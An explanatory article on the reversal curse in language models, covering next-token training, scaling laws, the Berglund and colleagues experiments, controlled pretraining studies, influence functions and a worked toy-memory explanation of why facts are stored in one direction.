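# The reversal curse and other simple generalization failures cited against scaling

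## How language models store facts, and why small failures count in the scaling debate

A language model is a computer program, such as the one behind ChatGPT, that writes by predicting text piece by piece. The reversal curse is the failure of such a model to give a fact in the opposite order from its training text. *The Reversal Curse* (Berglund, Tong and colleagues, 2023) showed that a model trained on "A is B" may be unable to answer when given B and asked for A. In 2024 other researchers reported that leading models failed a one-line question about how many sisters a girl's brother has.

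Both findings became part of a dispute about scaling, which means improving models by increasing their size, training data and computation rather than changing the method. Sceptics took the failures as evidence that larger models of the same kind would not reach general intelligence. *The Reversal Curse* (2023), a post on the linguistics blog Language Log, presented the first finding as one of the clearest recent arguments for combining neural networks with symbolic rules, or at least against expecting size alone to solve everything. Judging that argument requires some understanding of how a model learns a fact and what improves when a model grows.

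### Predicting the next token

A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. In training, it receives the beginning of a text and assigns every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program then computes the model's error, or loss, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. The loss, measured in nats, is 0 when that probability is 1 and grows as the probability shrinks.

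Berglund and colleagues use the sentence "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" as an example. Suppose that each word is one token. The sentence then gives the model nine predictions to make, shown here with invented probabilities:

| Text so far | Next token | Probability | Loss (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valentina | Tereshkova | 0.02 | 3.91 |
| Valentina Tereshkova | was | 0.25 | 1.39 |
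| … Tereshkova was | the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| … was the | first | 0.80 | 0.22 |
| … the first | woman | 0.90 | 0.11 |
| … first woman | to | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| … woman to | travel | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| … to travel | to | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| … travel to | space | 0.90 | 0.11 |

The average loss over the sentence is about 1.12 nats. To reduce it, the training program slightly adjusts the model's weights (also called parameters), the numbers that determine its predictions. Large models have billions of them. After many adjustments on many texts, the model assigns higher probability to the tokens that actually come next. The model is autoregressive, meaning it predicts each token only from the text before it.

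### How facts get into the weights

The first and largest round of this training is pretraining, on a broad collection of text. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) used 20.3 million documents gathered from links on Reddit, about 23 billion tokens. Fine-tuning is further training of an already trained model on a smaller, chosen set of texts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on short sentences about invented celebrities, such as the film director Daphne Barrington. Both stages change the weights. In-weights knowledge is whatever the model can use afterwards without that information appearing in the prompt.

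*Open Problems and a Hypothetical Path Forward in LLM Knowledge Paradigms* (2025) describes a language model's stored knowledge as statistical associations between tokens. The weights contain no list of sentences for the model to look up. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) studied how such associations form by training small models from scratch on biographies of invented people, each with a name and six attributes, such as a birthplace and an employer. For each person, they held back some sentence patterns for testing, so that a model could not succeed by repeating memorized sentences.

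Learning went through three phases. The models first learned which birthplaces or employers were common overall. Progress then stalled, and the length of the stall grew almost in proportion to the number of people. The models began to connect particular people with particular attributes only after the stall. Zucchet and colleagues trace it to the formation of circuits in the attention layers, which carry information from one position in the text to another. Drawing on earlier research, they describe recall in a trained model roughly as follows. An early attention layer gathers the pieces of a name at its last token. The feed-forward layers, which process each position separately, then act like a key-value store, with the name as the key and facts about the person as the values. A later attention layer selects the attribute needed in the sentence.

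This storage is fragile. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned a model on facts about new people, it quickly lost stored facts about the old ones. Storage is also limited. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-family models on random data, which has no patterns to learn and can only be memorized, and estimated a capacity of about 3.6 bits per parameter. At that rate, their largest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, could hold a little under 700 megabytes. A larger model can store more facts, but capacity alone does not determine which questions a stored fact will help it answer.

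### Facts in the prompt, and reasoning written out

One of the invented people in the biographies is James Frida Zhu, born in Shanghai. If a user asks where Zhu was born, a model trained on the biographies has to recall the answer from its weights, and a model not trained on them can only guess. If the user pastes "James Frida Zhu is a native of Shanghai" above the question, either model can get the answer from the prompt. The pasted sentence is in-context information, as is anything the model has already written in its reply. In-context information does not change the weights, and *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that it is gone at the next call to the model unless someone puts it into the prompt again.

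A language model can use a fact far more reliably when it is in the prompt than when it is stored in the weights. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues (2025) compared the two in *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, mainly using Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash. They fine-tuned the model on Berglund and colleagues' facts about invented celebrities, and separately put all the facts in the prompt. They then tested the facts in reverse order by checking which of four names the model rated most probable for a description. With the facts in the prompt, the model was right nearly every time. After fine-tuning, it was almost never right, which is worse than guessing, because it always rated names that had appeared at the end of training sentences as more probable. The near-zero score therefore partly reflects which wrong answers were offered. The gap was also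 narrower when the facts belonged to a connected body of knowledge about categories of animals and objects. Fine-tuning alone then gave some above-chance success on reversals, perhaps because the model could also infer the answer from related facts.

A model can also supply itself with in-context information by writing out intermediate reasoning, called a chain of thought, before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 and bought 6 more. When the examples in the prompt gave only answers, the model answered 27. When they included the steps, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. The method helped only models with around 100 billion parameters or more. The gain disappeared when the model wrote a row of dots instead of the steps,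 which suggests that the improvement depends on the content of the steps and not only on extra computation.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write a long chain of thought before answering. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek trained one. The developers collected thousands of examples of written-out thinking and then applied reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts a problem many times and training strengthens what earned a reward. For mathematics and programming problems, the reward was 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, according to *A look under the hood of DeepSeek's AI models doesn't provide all the answers* in Science News.

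### What scaling improves

A scaling law is a formula, fitted to experiments, that relates a model's average loss to the resources that went into it. Kaplan and colleagues trained models with between 768 and 1.5 billion parameters, on datasets of 22 million to 23 billion tokens, and found that loss fell smoothly along power laws. Where the number of parameters *N* is the only limit, their fit is

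L(*N*) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / *N*)^0.076

Doubling the parameters multiplies the loss by about 0.95. The scaling exponent is 0.095 for training data and 0.050 for computation, so ten times the computation, if allocated well, lowers the loss by about 11 percent. The curves must eventually flatten, because no model can predict text perfectly. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that slopes differ between experimental settings, so a scaling law is a fit to particular settings rather than a universal theorem.

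All these formulas describe loss averaged over tokens. In the Tereshkova sentence, a second model might assign a higher probability, 0.9, to "was", "the" and both occurrences of "to", and leave every other probability unchanged. Its average loss would fall from 1.12 to 0.79 nats, but it would be no better at producing the surname. Simple questions of a rare kind contribute almost nothing to an average over billions of tokens, so the average can keep improving while models still answer those questions incorrectly. Kaplan and colleagues left open whether lower loss would lead to better performance on relevant language tasks.

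Later work suggests that lower loss often does improve performance on specific tasks, though irregularly. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18 (39 percent). On others, performance got worse with scale, rose and fell, jumped suddenly, or showed too much noise or no trend. Some of this irregularity comes from how the experiments were set up. For example, a test of common-sense questions looked erratic in one study but followed a clean curve in another. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) also cites evidence that loss tracks capability closely as long as the pretraining data stays the same. Loss is therefore a useful guide to a model's general ability but doesn't reliably predict how it will do on any single task.

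"Scaling" has meanwhile come to cover more than pretraining. Developers also scale reinforcement learning. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, report that the training of DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a forerunner of R1, spent only 3.75 percent as much computation on reinforcement learning as on pretraining, and that OpenAI increased such computation more than tenfold between its reasoning models o1 and o3. In their own experiments, mostly on mathematics problems, success followed an S-shaped curve:

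R(*C*) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / *C*)^B)

Here R is the share of attempts that succeed after computation *C*, R₀ is its starting level and A is its ceiling. C_mid is the computation at which the model has made half of its gain, and B sets how steeply the curve climbs. More computation brings a given training recipe closer to its ceiling, but a different recipe or a larger model can change the ceiling. For example, using more precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61.

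Developers can also scale the computation a model uses while answering, mainly by letting it write a longer chain of thought. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* reports that o1 kept improving with more reinforcement learning and with more time spent thinking.

Whether the sceptics were right depends on which kind of scaling they meant. A sceptic who held that larger pretraining runs alone would not fix a certain failure is not refuted when a reasoning model gets the question right. Wei and colleagues, who were not critics of large models, wrote in 2022 that size alone had not brought high performance on arithmetic and other hard reasoning tasks. The same success would count heavily against the much stronger claim that no autoregressive model would ever get such questions right, whatever computation it received. Reinforcement learning makes it hard to separate scaling from changes of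 method, because introducing it was a change of method but increasing it afterwards was scaling.

### Why simple failures seemed more telling than hard ones

A student who understands fractions may still get a difficult exam question about them wrong, but should get an easy one right, so failing the easy question is stronger evidence that the student doesn't understand. A person who has learned that Tereshkova was the first woman in space can name the first woman in space, and Berglund and colleagues call this step "such a basic form of generalization that it seems trivial". The sceptics reasoned that a model which passes difficult examinations but fails a question this simple probably passed them by reproducing answers from similar text it had seen, and failed the simple question because its order or wording differed from that text. Zucchet and colleagues distinguish knowing that Paris is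 the capital of France, which they call knowledge, from remembering the exact sentence "Paris is the capital of France", which they call memorization. The sceptics took the easy mistakes to show that models had only memorized what they seemed to know, and that a larger model would mainly memorize more.

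## The reversal curse experiments and their results

Berglund and colleagues released their paper in September 2023 and presented it at the International Conference on Learning Representations in 2024. They claim, for example, that a model trained on "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" is no more likely to give Barrington's name than a random name when asked who directed "A Journey Through Time". In symbols, P(*n* | *d*) is no higher than P(*n*ᵣ | *d*), where *d* is the description, *n* the correct name and *n*ᵣ a random one. The forward direction is the order in which the fact appeared in training, and the reverse direction is the opposite.

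### When "B is A" follows from "A is B"

Failing to reverse a fact is a mistake only if the reversed fact is true and the question about it has a definite answer. "Valentina Tereshkova was the first woman to travel to space" can be reversed because the description fits only her. If the fact is just that she was a cosmonaut, a request for the name of a cosmonaut has many correct answers, including Yuri Gagarin. Berglund and colleagues intended each of their descriptions to fit only one person, and *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024), a later study of the same data, also describes them as unique to one person.

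*An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) uses a more general definition that covers the many facts linking two things by a relation other than identity. The reverse of a statement *aRb* is *bR*⁻¹*a*, where *R*⁻¹ is the inverse of the relation *R*. For example, the inverse of "is the mother of" is "is a child of". Mary Lee Pfeiffer is the mother of the actor Tom Cruise, so Tom Cruise is a child of Mary Lee Pfeiffer. Swapping the names without inverting the relation would make the statement false. Even the correct inverse can have several answers, because a mother may have several children.

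Berglund and colleagues propose logical implications for future tests and give the pair "X implies Y" and "Not X implies not Y". The second statement doesn't follow from the first, so a model would be right to reject the pair. Rain makes a street wet, but a street can also be wet on a dry day because someone has washed it. The first statement does imply "Not Y implies not X", so if the street is dry, it isn't raining.

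A fair test of reversal therefore needs more than a fact and its mirror image:

- The reverse question must have one correct answer, or the scoring must accept every correct answer.
- The model must be able to give the same fact in the forward direction. Otherwise it may simply not have learned the fact.
- The training data and the prompt must not contain the fact in the reverse order.
- There must be no detour to the answer, such as a surname that parent and child share.
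- The model must be able to handle the form of the question, and nothing in its training should discourage an answer.
- The score needs a comparison with chance.

These conditions are hard to meet with real facts and a commercial model, because outsiders don't know what text the model was trained on. Berglund and colleagues' main experiment avoids this problem by using invented people.

### Teaching a model about invented celebrities

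The researchers had GPT-4 generate names and descriptions, then paired them at random. *Delving into the Reversal Curse* explains that random pairing keeps the facts from conflicting with the pretraining text or already appearing in it. The researchers then divided the facts into three subsets of 30. In one subset, the name always came first, as in the sentence about Daphne Barrington. In another, the description always came first, as in "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". In the third, each fact appeared in both orders, in separate training texts, so that the model could learn that a fact stated in one order also tends to appear in the other.

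Each fact came in 30 wordings because earlier work had found that paraphrases help a model generalize. One wording calls Barrington "the acclaimed director of the virtual reality masterpiece". The paraphrases kept the order of the original. Facts in the both-orders subset had 30 wordings in each order, which brought the total to 3,600 short training texts. Berglund and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-3 on these texts, then tested it with ten new wordings for each of the 60 one-order facts. They accepted only an exact match with the expected name or description.

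| Order in the training sentences | Questions in the same order | Questions in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

These are average scores for the largest GPT-3 model, which has 175 billion parameters. The 50.0 percent score is low partly because a model is less likely to reproduce a long description word for word than a name. In the reverse direction, the model did worse than picking at random from the 30 names in a subset, which would be right 3.3 percent of the time. This fits the finding by Lampinen and colleagues that fine-tuned models favour names from the ends of training sentences, since those names are wrong for every reversed question.

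An exact-match score of zero could hide partial learning. Training could, for example, raise the probability of "Daphne Barrington" a thousandfold and still leave another name more likely. Berglund and colleagues therefore also compared the log-probability of the correct name with that of a random name from the training set, using the subset that put names first. In one run of the 175-billion-parameter model, the description gave the correct name no measurable advantage. The average log-probability was −10.47 for the correct name and −10.28 for the random one, which correspond to probabilities of about 1 in 35,000 and 1 in 29,000.

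They repeated the comparison with four sizes of GPT-3, using three fine-tuning runs of each. The table below shows the log-probability of the correct name minus that of the random name. A model that had learned the reverse direction would have a clearly positive value.

| Parameters | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 350 million | −0.15 | −0.43 | −0.97 |
| 1.3 billion | −0.99 | −0.28 | −0.45 |
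| 6.7 billion | −0.80 | −0.56 | −0.94 |
| 175 billion | −0.19 | −0.70 | +0.28 |

None of the twelve differences was statistically significant. The random name was slightly ahead in eleven of them, but the runs all used the same 30 facts, so they are not twelve separate pieces of evidence. The important result for the scaling debate is that a 500-fold increase in parameters produced no visible improvement. This result covers only one family of models and one way of adding facts, and it doesn't settle whether a larger pretraining set would more often supply a fact in both orders, which would make reversal unnecessary.

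Berglund and colleagues also tried to eliminate the failure by varying the batch size and learning rate, which control how many texts go into each adjustment of the weights and how large the adjustment is. The reverse score stayed near zero, both for the 350-million-parameter GPT-3 and for Llama-7b, a model from Meta. Next, they tried enlarging the dataset to 40,000 texts, with 100 facts per subset and 100 wordings per fact. The small GPT-3 model then recalled 99.9 percent of names in the description-first order and none of the facts in reverse.

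Finally, they tried prompt tuning on Llama-7b. This method leaves the model's weights unchanged and adjusts only a short string of artificial tokens in front of the input. After training on 30 wordings of the Barrington fact, the model's loss when predicting her name was about the same after the right description as after unrelated ones. Together, these attempts suggest that an unlucky choice of settings probably doesn't explain the failure, although Berglund and colleagues acknowledge that no number of failed attempts can prove that no setting would work.

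### The same facts in the prompt

As a further control, Berglund and colleagues put a fact in GPT-3's prompt, followed by the reverse question, and included three worked examples of the task. They tested four model sizes in both orders. Seven of the eight scores were 100 percent, and the other, from the smallest model, was 96.67 percent. The models could thus handle the question and use a fact from the prompt in the opposite order, so the failure behind their zero scores after fine-tuning concerns knowledge stored in their weights.

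The control is easy, though, because the statement in the prompt contains only one name. A model can pass by copying that name, even if it doesn't grasp that identity works both ways. Borazjanizadeh and McClelland (2025), in *Modeling Language as a Sequence of Thoughts*, used a test in which copying can fail. Each prompt had a statement such as "The son of Michael is John", followed by the start of a second sentence, "The father of John is". The statement contains two names, and the relation changes from son to father. The researchers compared the probabilities of "Michael" and "John" as the next word over 1,000 such prompts.

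Small GPT-2-type models that the researchers trained on 12 to 50 million tokens of Wikipedia text gave the higher probability to "John", probably because they were copying the word that followed "is" in the first sentence. With more training text, the gap in favour of the wrong name widened up to 30 million tokens and narrowed only slightly at 50 million. OpenAI's original GPT-2, trained on far more text, made the same mistake. Mistral 7B, a larger and more recent model, largely avoided it.

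Borazjanizadeh and McClelland also tested their own design, which stores a summary of each sentence in a separate memory. As its training data grew from 12 to 50 million tokens, the wrong name fell from about 12 times as probable as the right one to about 3 times. Directional bias can therefore also affect facts in the prompt, at least in weak models. But the bias disappears in a stronger ordinary model, whereas Berglund and colleagues found that larger models did no better on facts stored by fine-tuning.

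### Reversed instructions

Berglund and colleagues ran another fine-tuning experiment with instructions instead of facts about people. They wrote 1,100 question-answer pairs, such as "What was your favorite book as a child?" and "Charlotte's Web". One group of models trained on instructions with the question first, in the form "Answer [question] with [answer]". Another group trained on the same content with the answer first, in the form "Answer with [answer] when you see [question]". For 1,000 of the pairs, the training data also included the question followed by its answer, as an example of following the instruction. For the other 100, the training data included only the instruction, and the researchers tested whether the models would follow it.

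The experiment used Llama-1 models of three sizes, up to about 30 billion parameters. All of them gave the required answer more than 80 percent of the time when the instruction had put the question first, but less than 7 percent of the time when it had put the answer first. Even these few correct answers were probably not a sign of learning, since a model that responds to a question about a favourite book with some book title from its training data will occasionally be right by chance. In longer training runs, the answer-first score kept varying between 0 and 7 percent.

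The experiment extends the finding beyond sentences with "is". It also gives the models a much stronger hint than the celebrity data did. For each of the 1,000 worked examples, the answer-first models trained on both the instruction, with the answer before the question, and the exchange itself, with the question before the answer. The models still did not learn to reverse the order for the remaining 100.

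### Real celebrities and their parents

Both fine-tuning experiments train a finished model on a small amount of artificial text. To see whether something similar happens with facts from pretraining, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 to name the mother and father of each of the 1,000 most popular celebrities on the film website IMDb. It named the parent 79 percent of the time, which gave them 1,573 pairs of parent and child. They then asked GPT-4 to name a child of the parent in each pair, and it named the celebrity for 33 percent of the pairs. In their best-known example, GPT-4 correctly named Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but could not name Pfeiffer's son.

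GPT-4's forward score of 79 percent and reverse score of 33 percent have different denominators. The first appears to be a share of 2,000 questions, two for each celebrity, while the second is a share of the 1,573 pairs that GPT-4 had already got right in the forward direction. Its forward score on those pairs is therefore 100 percent, so the gap is wider than the two figures suggest. However, the scoring favoured the reverse direction, because the researchers asked each reverse question ten times and counted a success if the celebrity's name came up at least once. They also report a score of 28 percent, which is probably the average over single tries, since they scored GPT-3.5 that way in the same chart.

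The researchers asked GPT-4 each question ten times because the prompt was "Name a child of" followed by the parent's name, and GPT-4 could correctly name a brother or sister of the celebrity instead. Repeating the question made the celebrity's name more likely to appear, but a correct sibling still didn't count as a success, so some of the recorded failures may have been true answers.

OpenAI may also have fine-tuned GPT-4 to avoid revealing information about individuals, which would make it less likely to answer a question about an unknown woman's children. To check this, Berglund and colleagues tested Llama-1 models without such training, and these were also much better at naming the parent than the child. Privacy training therefore can't be the whole explanation, though it may have lowered GPT-4's score.

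The larger problem is that nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the pretraining data mentioned each parent before the child. Berglund and colleagues suspect that sentences starting with the parent are rarer, which would produce the gap if models can't reverse what they learn. For that reason, they call their conclusions from this experiment somewhat tentative. The result also depended on the prompt. In a post on the Alignment Forum, an AI safety research website, Berglund, Tong and colleagues noted that GPT-4 could sometimes name Tom Cruise when the question was worded differently. They expected more reliable failures with less famous people whose surname differs from their parent's, such as the actor Gabriel Macht. These findings describe the GPT-4 of 2023, and the scores are now of historical interest, but the experiment suggested that the laboratory effect might also occur in ordinary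 use.

### Models trained from scratch

Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) independently found the same failure and reported it in *Physics of Language Models* a few days after Berglund and colleagues. Their evidence about pretraining is stronger because they controlled all of it. They created biographies of 100,000 invented people, such as Anya Briar Forger, born on October 2, 1996, in Princeton. Each biography began with the person's name and gave a birth date, birthplace, university, subject of study, employer and place of work. The researchers trained small models on only these biographies before adding questions.

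The researchers then asked the models to name a person from a description. In the easiest version of this task, they supplied all six facts about the person and asked only for the first name. They trained the models on such questions, with answers, for half of the people and tested them on the other half, so an unfamiliar question format could not explain a failure. Accuracy on the test half was still close to zero.

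More varied training text did not help models answer reversed questions. Allen-Zhu and Li wrote five versions of each biography, with different wording and the sentences in random order, and in one dataset they repeated the full name at the start of every sentence. Varying the wording and order was enough for the models to answer forward questions, such as where a person was born, with an average accuracy above 96 percent, but it had no such effect on questions that asked for the name. Mixing the questions into the pretraining data, using datasets of up to 5 million people, training models about five and a half times as large, and switching to the Llama and Mistral architectures didn't help either. Accuracy on these questions improved only when the researchers rewrote the biographies to put some of the facts before the name, so that the model no longer had to reverse anything.

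Allen-Zhu and Li acknowledge that some of the ten questions were unfair tests of reversal. In one, the model had to give the full name of the person born on a certain date. The data allowed for 67,200 birth dates, fewer than the number of people, so most people shared theirs with someone else. Even a perfect database that picked at random among the matches would name the intended person only about 52 percent of the time. Shared birth dates can't explain scores near zero, however, and the question that gave all six facts avoids the problem because two people would almost never match on all six.

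Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that generative language models "cannot perform inverse knowledge search, period". Their controlled experiments support this for models with fewer than a billion parameters, trained the way they trained theirs. They extrapolate to all generative language models, and back this up with tests of GPT-4 from the summer of 2023, which they offer only as illustrations because they did not know its training data. Given a sentence from *Pride and Prejudice*, GPT-4 produced the next sentence 65.9 percent of the time and the previous one 0.8 percent of the time.

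GPT-4 did much better at finding the previous verse in the Bible. It first wrote down the number of the verse in the question, subtracted one and then recalled the verse with that number. Bible verses appear online with their numbers sometimes before and sometimes after the text, so each step followed an order found in the training data. A correct answer of this kind doesn't show that the model reversed anything, because a model can use chain of thought to avoid the problem when the training data contain the orders it needs. A test of reversal itself has to rule out such workarounds.

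Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse*, argue that the reversal curse still appears after training on trillions of tokens. A few words and names are extremely common and most are rare, so even a collection the size of the internet will contain many facts only a handful of times, and some of them only in one order.

### Tracing answers back to training text

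The other independent confirmation came from influence functions, a method that doesn't require the model to reverse anything. They estimate how much the probability of a particular output would change if one more text were added to the training data. The estimate comes from a calculation around the trained model's weights, so the model doesn't have to be retrained for each text. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, August 2023) applied the method to pretrained models with up to 52 billion parameters. The paper came out a month before the reversal curse was named.

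"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" reports an effect of word order in ordinary facts. For the sentence "The first President of the United States was George Washington", the study searched for the training texts that did most to raise the probability of Washington's name. The most influential texts consistently mentioned the first president before they mentioned Washington. In the larger models, the exact phrasing could vary a good deal, but the order stayed the same.

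To test this, the researchers wrote training sentences about things that don't exist, such as "The first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff". They calculated how much various other sentences would help a model complete this one with the right name. Rewordings had a strong influence as long as they kept the meaning and put Pfaff's name last. The reversed sentence, "Zorald Pfaff was the first President of the Republic of Astrobia", had much less influence, and its influence stayed the same when the researchers removed the part about the presidency. It helped slightly by making the string "Zorald Pfaff" more familiar, but not by linking Pfaff to the office. The results followed the same pattern for a second invented fact, about a substance made of "hydrogenium and oxium".

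This agrees closely with the log-probabilities that Berglund and colleagues measured. In both cases, the model learned nothing detectable from sentences in the wrong order about which name belongs to which description. Grosse and colleagues found a similar effect in translation. When the task was to translate English into Mandarin, the most helpful training texts mostly gave the English first. In one example, swapping the order of the two languages cut a text's influence score from 0.116 to 0.030. The Mandarin sentences alone scored 0.020, so the English contributed little to the remaining 0.030.

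Influence functions describe small changes around the final weights, and Grosse and colleagues caution that the calculation could miss ways of learning that develop over the whole course of training. They also considered only some of the model's layers and searched only part of the training data. They wrote that models might still learn to generalize across word orders by a process the method cannot detect. Allen-Zhu and Li's experiments are better evidence on that point because they trained their models from scratch and tested the results. But their models had far fewer than 52 billion parameters, so neither study alone rules out that a large model could learn to reverse facts over a full pretraining run.

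## Why training on next words stores a fact in one direction

Berglund and colleagues left the cause of the reversal curse mostly to later research, but they sketched an explanation. When a model trains on "A is B", the update to its weights may add some information about B to the model's representation of A. The update depends only on how well the model has just predicted B from A, so it need not add information about A to the representation of B, even though that would make sense. Berglund and colleagues call the update myopic because it doesn't account for the possibility that someone will later give the model B and ask for A. We can make this explanation exact using a memory small enough to work out by hand.

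### One update in a toy memory

The toy memory reads one token, *x*, and gives every token *y* in its vocabulary a score for coming next:

s(*y* | *x*) = u(*y*) · W v(*x*)

The input vector v(*x*) is a list of numbers that represents *x* as an input to the memory. The output vector u(*y*) represents *y* as a candidate for the next token. W is a grid of weights that training adjusts. For now, the vectors stay fixed. The dot means multiplying matching entries of two vectors and adding the results. This product is large for vectors that point the same way and zero for vectors at right angles. To turn the scores into probabilities, the memory raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by their sum.

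Suppose the training text is the pair A, B. The loss is −ln p(B | A), and a training step of size η moves W in the direction that lowers this loss fastest. Calculus gives the change as

ΔW = η [u(B) − ū] v(A)ᵀ

where ū is the average of all the output vectors, weighted by the probabilities the memory gave them after A. The raised T means that the column of numbers on the left multiplies the row on the right to fill a grid. Putting this grid back into the formula for the score shows how much the score of any token *y* changes after any token *x*:

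Δs(*y* | *x*) = η × [u(*y*) · (u(B) − ū)] × [v(A) · v(*x*)]

In the forward direction, *x* is A, and the last factor is v(A) · v(A), which is always positive. In the reverse direction, *x* is B, and the last factor is v(A) · v(B), which is near zero for unrelated names. For example, two random vectors of length 1 with 768 entries, the width of a small GPT-2 model, typically have a dot product with a magnitude of about 0.04.

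This example uses a vocabulary of four tokens, Barrington, Journey, Hawthorne and Melodies, shortened from Berglund and colleagues' invented facts about a film director and a composer. Their output vectors are (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). The vector v(Barrington) is (1, 0) and v(Journey) is (0.1, 0.995), so their dot product is 0.1. All the weights start at zero, so every token has a starting probability of 25 percent. The training text is "Barrington Journey", and η is 4, far larger than in real training, so that one step has a visible effect.

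The average ū is (0.25, 0.25, 0.25, 0.25), so u(Journey) − ū is (−0.25, 0.75, −0.25, −0.25). After the update, the scores following Barrington are four times these numbers: −1, 3, −1 and −1. The scores following Journey are only a tenth as large, at −0.1, 0.3, −0.1 and −0.1, because the two input vectors overlap by 0.1. In probabilities:

| Next token | Before the update | After "Barrington" | After "Journey" |
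|---|---|---|---|
| Barrington | 25% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Journey | 25% | 94.8% | 33.2% |
| Hawthorne | 25% | 1.7% | 22.3% |
| Melodies | 25% | 1.7% | 22.3% |

The memory has learned to follow Barrington with Journey. When given Journey, however, the probability of Barrington has fallen slightly and equals that of Hawthorne, who has nothing to do with the film. Berglund and colleagues measured the same pattern in GPT-3, where the correct name was no more likely than a random one.

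More training on the same sentence doesn't teach the reverse direction, because every update contains the input vector v(A) as a factor. Training on other facts in both orders doesn't teach it either, because those updates contain the input vectors of other tokens. This memory can learn the reverse direction only from a training text in which Barrington follows Journey.

### Directed storage in larger models

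The update pairs a key, v(A), with a value, u(B) − ū. The memory returns the value when given the key, but not the reverse. Berglund and colleagues cite research that found a similar arrangement in trained language models. Mor Geva and colleagues concluded that the feed-forward layers represent facts as directed key-value pairs. Kevin Meng and colleagues edited a model's weights to change individual facts and found that the method did not work in both directions. Berglund and colleagues count this research as circumstantial evidence for the reversal curse because it did not test reversal directly.

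Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Theoretical Understanding of the 'Reversal Curse' via Training Dynamics*, followed the weights throughout training. Their simplest model is close to the toy, except that each token has the same fixed random vector whether it is the current token or the next one. The training data contain many pairs in both orders and one pair in a single order. They proved that, if the vectors have enough entries, the training loss can become arbitrarily small while the missing reverse answer stays about as unlikely as a random guess. This happens because W is not symmetric. If every vector has a single 1 and otherwise zeros, the score of token *j* after token *i* is one entry of W and the score of *i* after *j* is another, so training on one order raises the first entry without changing the second.

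They proved a similar result for a one-layer transformer under some simplifying assumptions. Transformers are the type of network behind today's language models. Each training sentence had three tokens, two for people or things and one for the relation between them. The model's probability for the right answer approached 1 on sentences in the training data. On the missing reverse sentences, it never rose above 1/*M*, where *M* is the number of tokens in the vocabulary.

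The researchers then trained a 24-layer GPT-2-style model on 200 pairs, of which 140 appeared in both orders and 60 in only one. The model learned the training sentences almost perfectly, but did no better than guessing on the 60 missing reversals. The scores linking those tokens in the untrained direction stayed close to zero. This experiment brings the theory closer to real models, although its 800-token vocabulary and single-token names are much simpler than ordinary text.

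Always strengthening both directions during training would cause other problems. Zhu, Huang and colleagues point out that a model trained on "John is tall" would then also learn "tall is John". They also show that a one-layer model that learns "A leads to B" and "B leads to C" from separate sentences doesn't automatically raise the score of C after A. It can still reach C if it first writes out B, which helps to explain why a chain of thought is useful.

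### Probabilities in one order only

The same problem is visible in the probabilities alone, without any reference to weights. Kitouni, Nolte and colleagues (2024), in *The Factorization Curse*, start from the chain rule of probability, which gives two ways to write the probability of a two-token text:

p(*x*₁, *x*₂) = p(*x*₁) p(*x*₂ | *x*₁) = p(*x*₂) p(*x*₁ | *x*₂)

Each way of breaking up the probability is called a factorization. A text of ten tokens has 3,628,800 of them, one for each order in which the tokens could be predicted. For a true probability distribution, they all give the same probability for the text. Next-token training fits only the left-to-right factorization, and a model can fit it perfectly while estimating the others poorly. Kitouni and colleagues call this the factorization curse and treat the reversal curse as one case of it.

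In principle, the forward probabilities are enough to answer a reverse question, because by Bayes' rule p(*x*₁ | *x*₂) is proportional to p(*x*₁) p(*x*₂ | *x*₁). Someone could check the probability the model assigns to "A Journey Through Time" after each of the 30 invented directors' and composers' names, and choose the name that gives the highest one. But a model that writes its answer token by token doesn't carry out this search.

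Kitouni and colleagues tested whether the training objective is responsible by keeping the facts the same and changing which tokens the model had to predict. Their alternative objective hides a random share of the tokens, from none to all, and trains the model to predict them from the rest. The table shows the percentage of exact answers.

| Facts | Next-token training, forward | Next-token training, reverse | Random masking, forward | Random masking, reverse |
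|---|---|---|---|---|
| Artificial keys and values | 100 | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Birth dates of 10,000 invented people | 100 | 0 | 100 | 68 |
| Facts in Wikipedia articles | 14 | 4.3 | 11 | 7.9 |

The researchers used different network designs for the two kinds of training, but they report consistent results when they used one design for both. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* also points to the training objective as a cause. GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80 percent on a reversal test where Llama scored 0.

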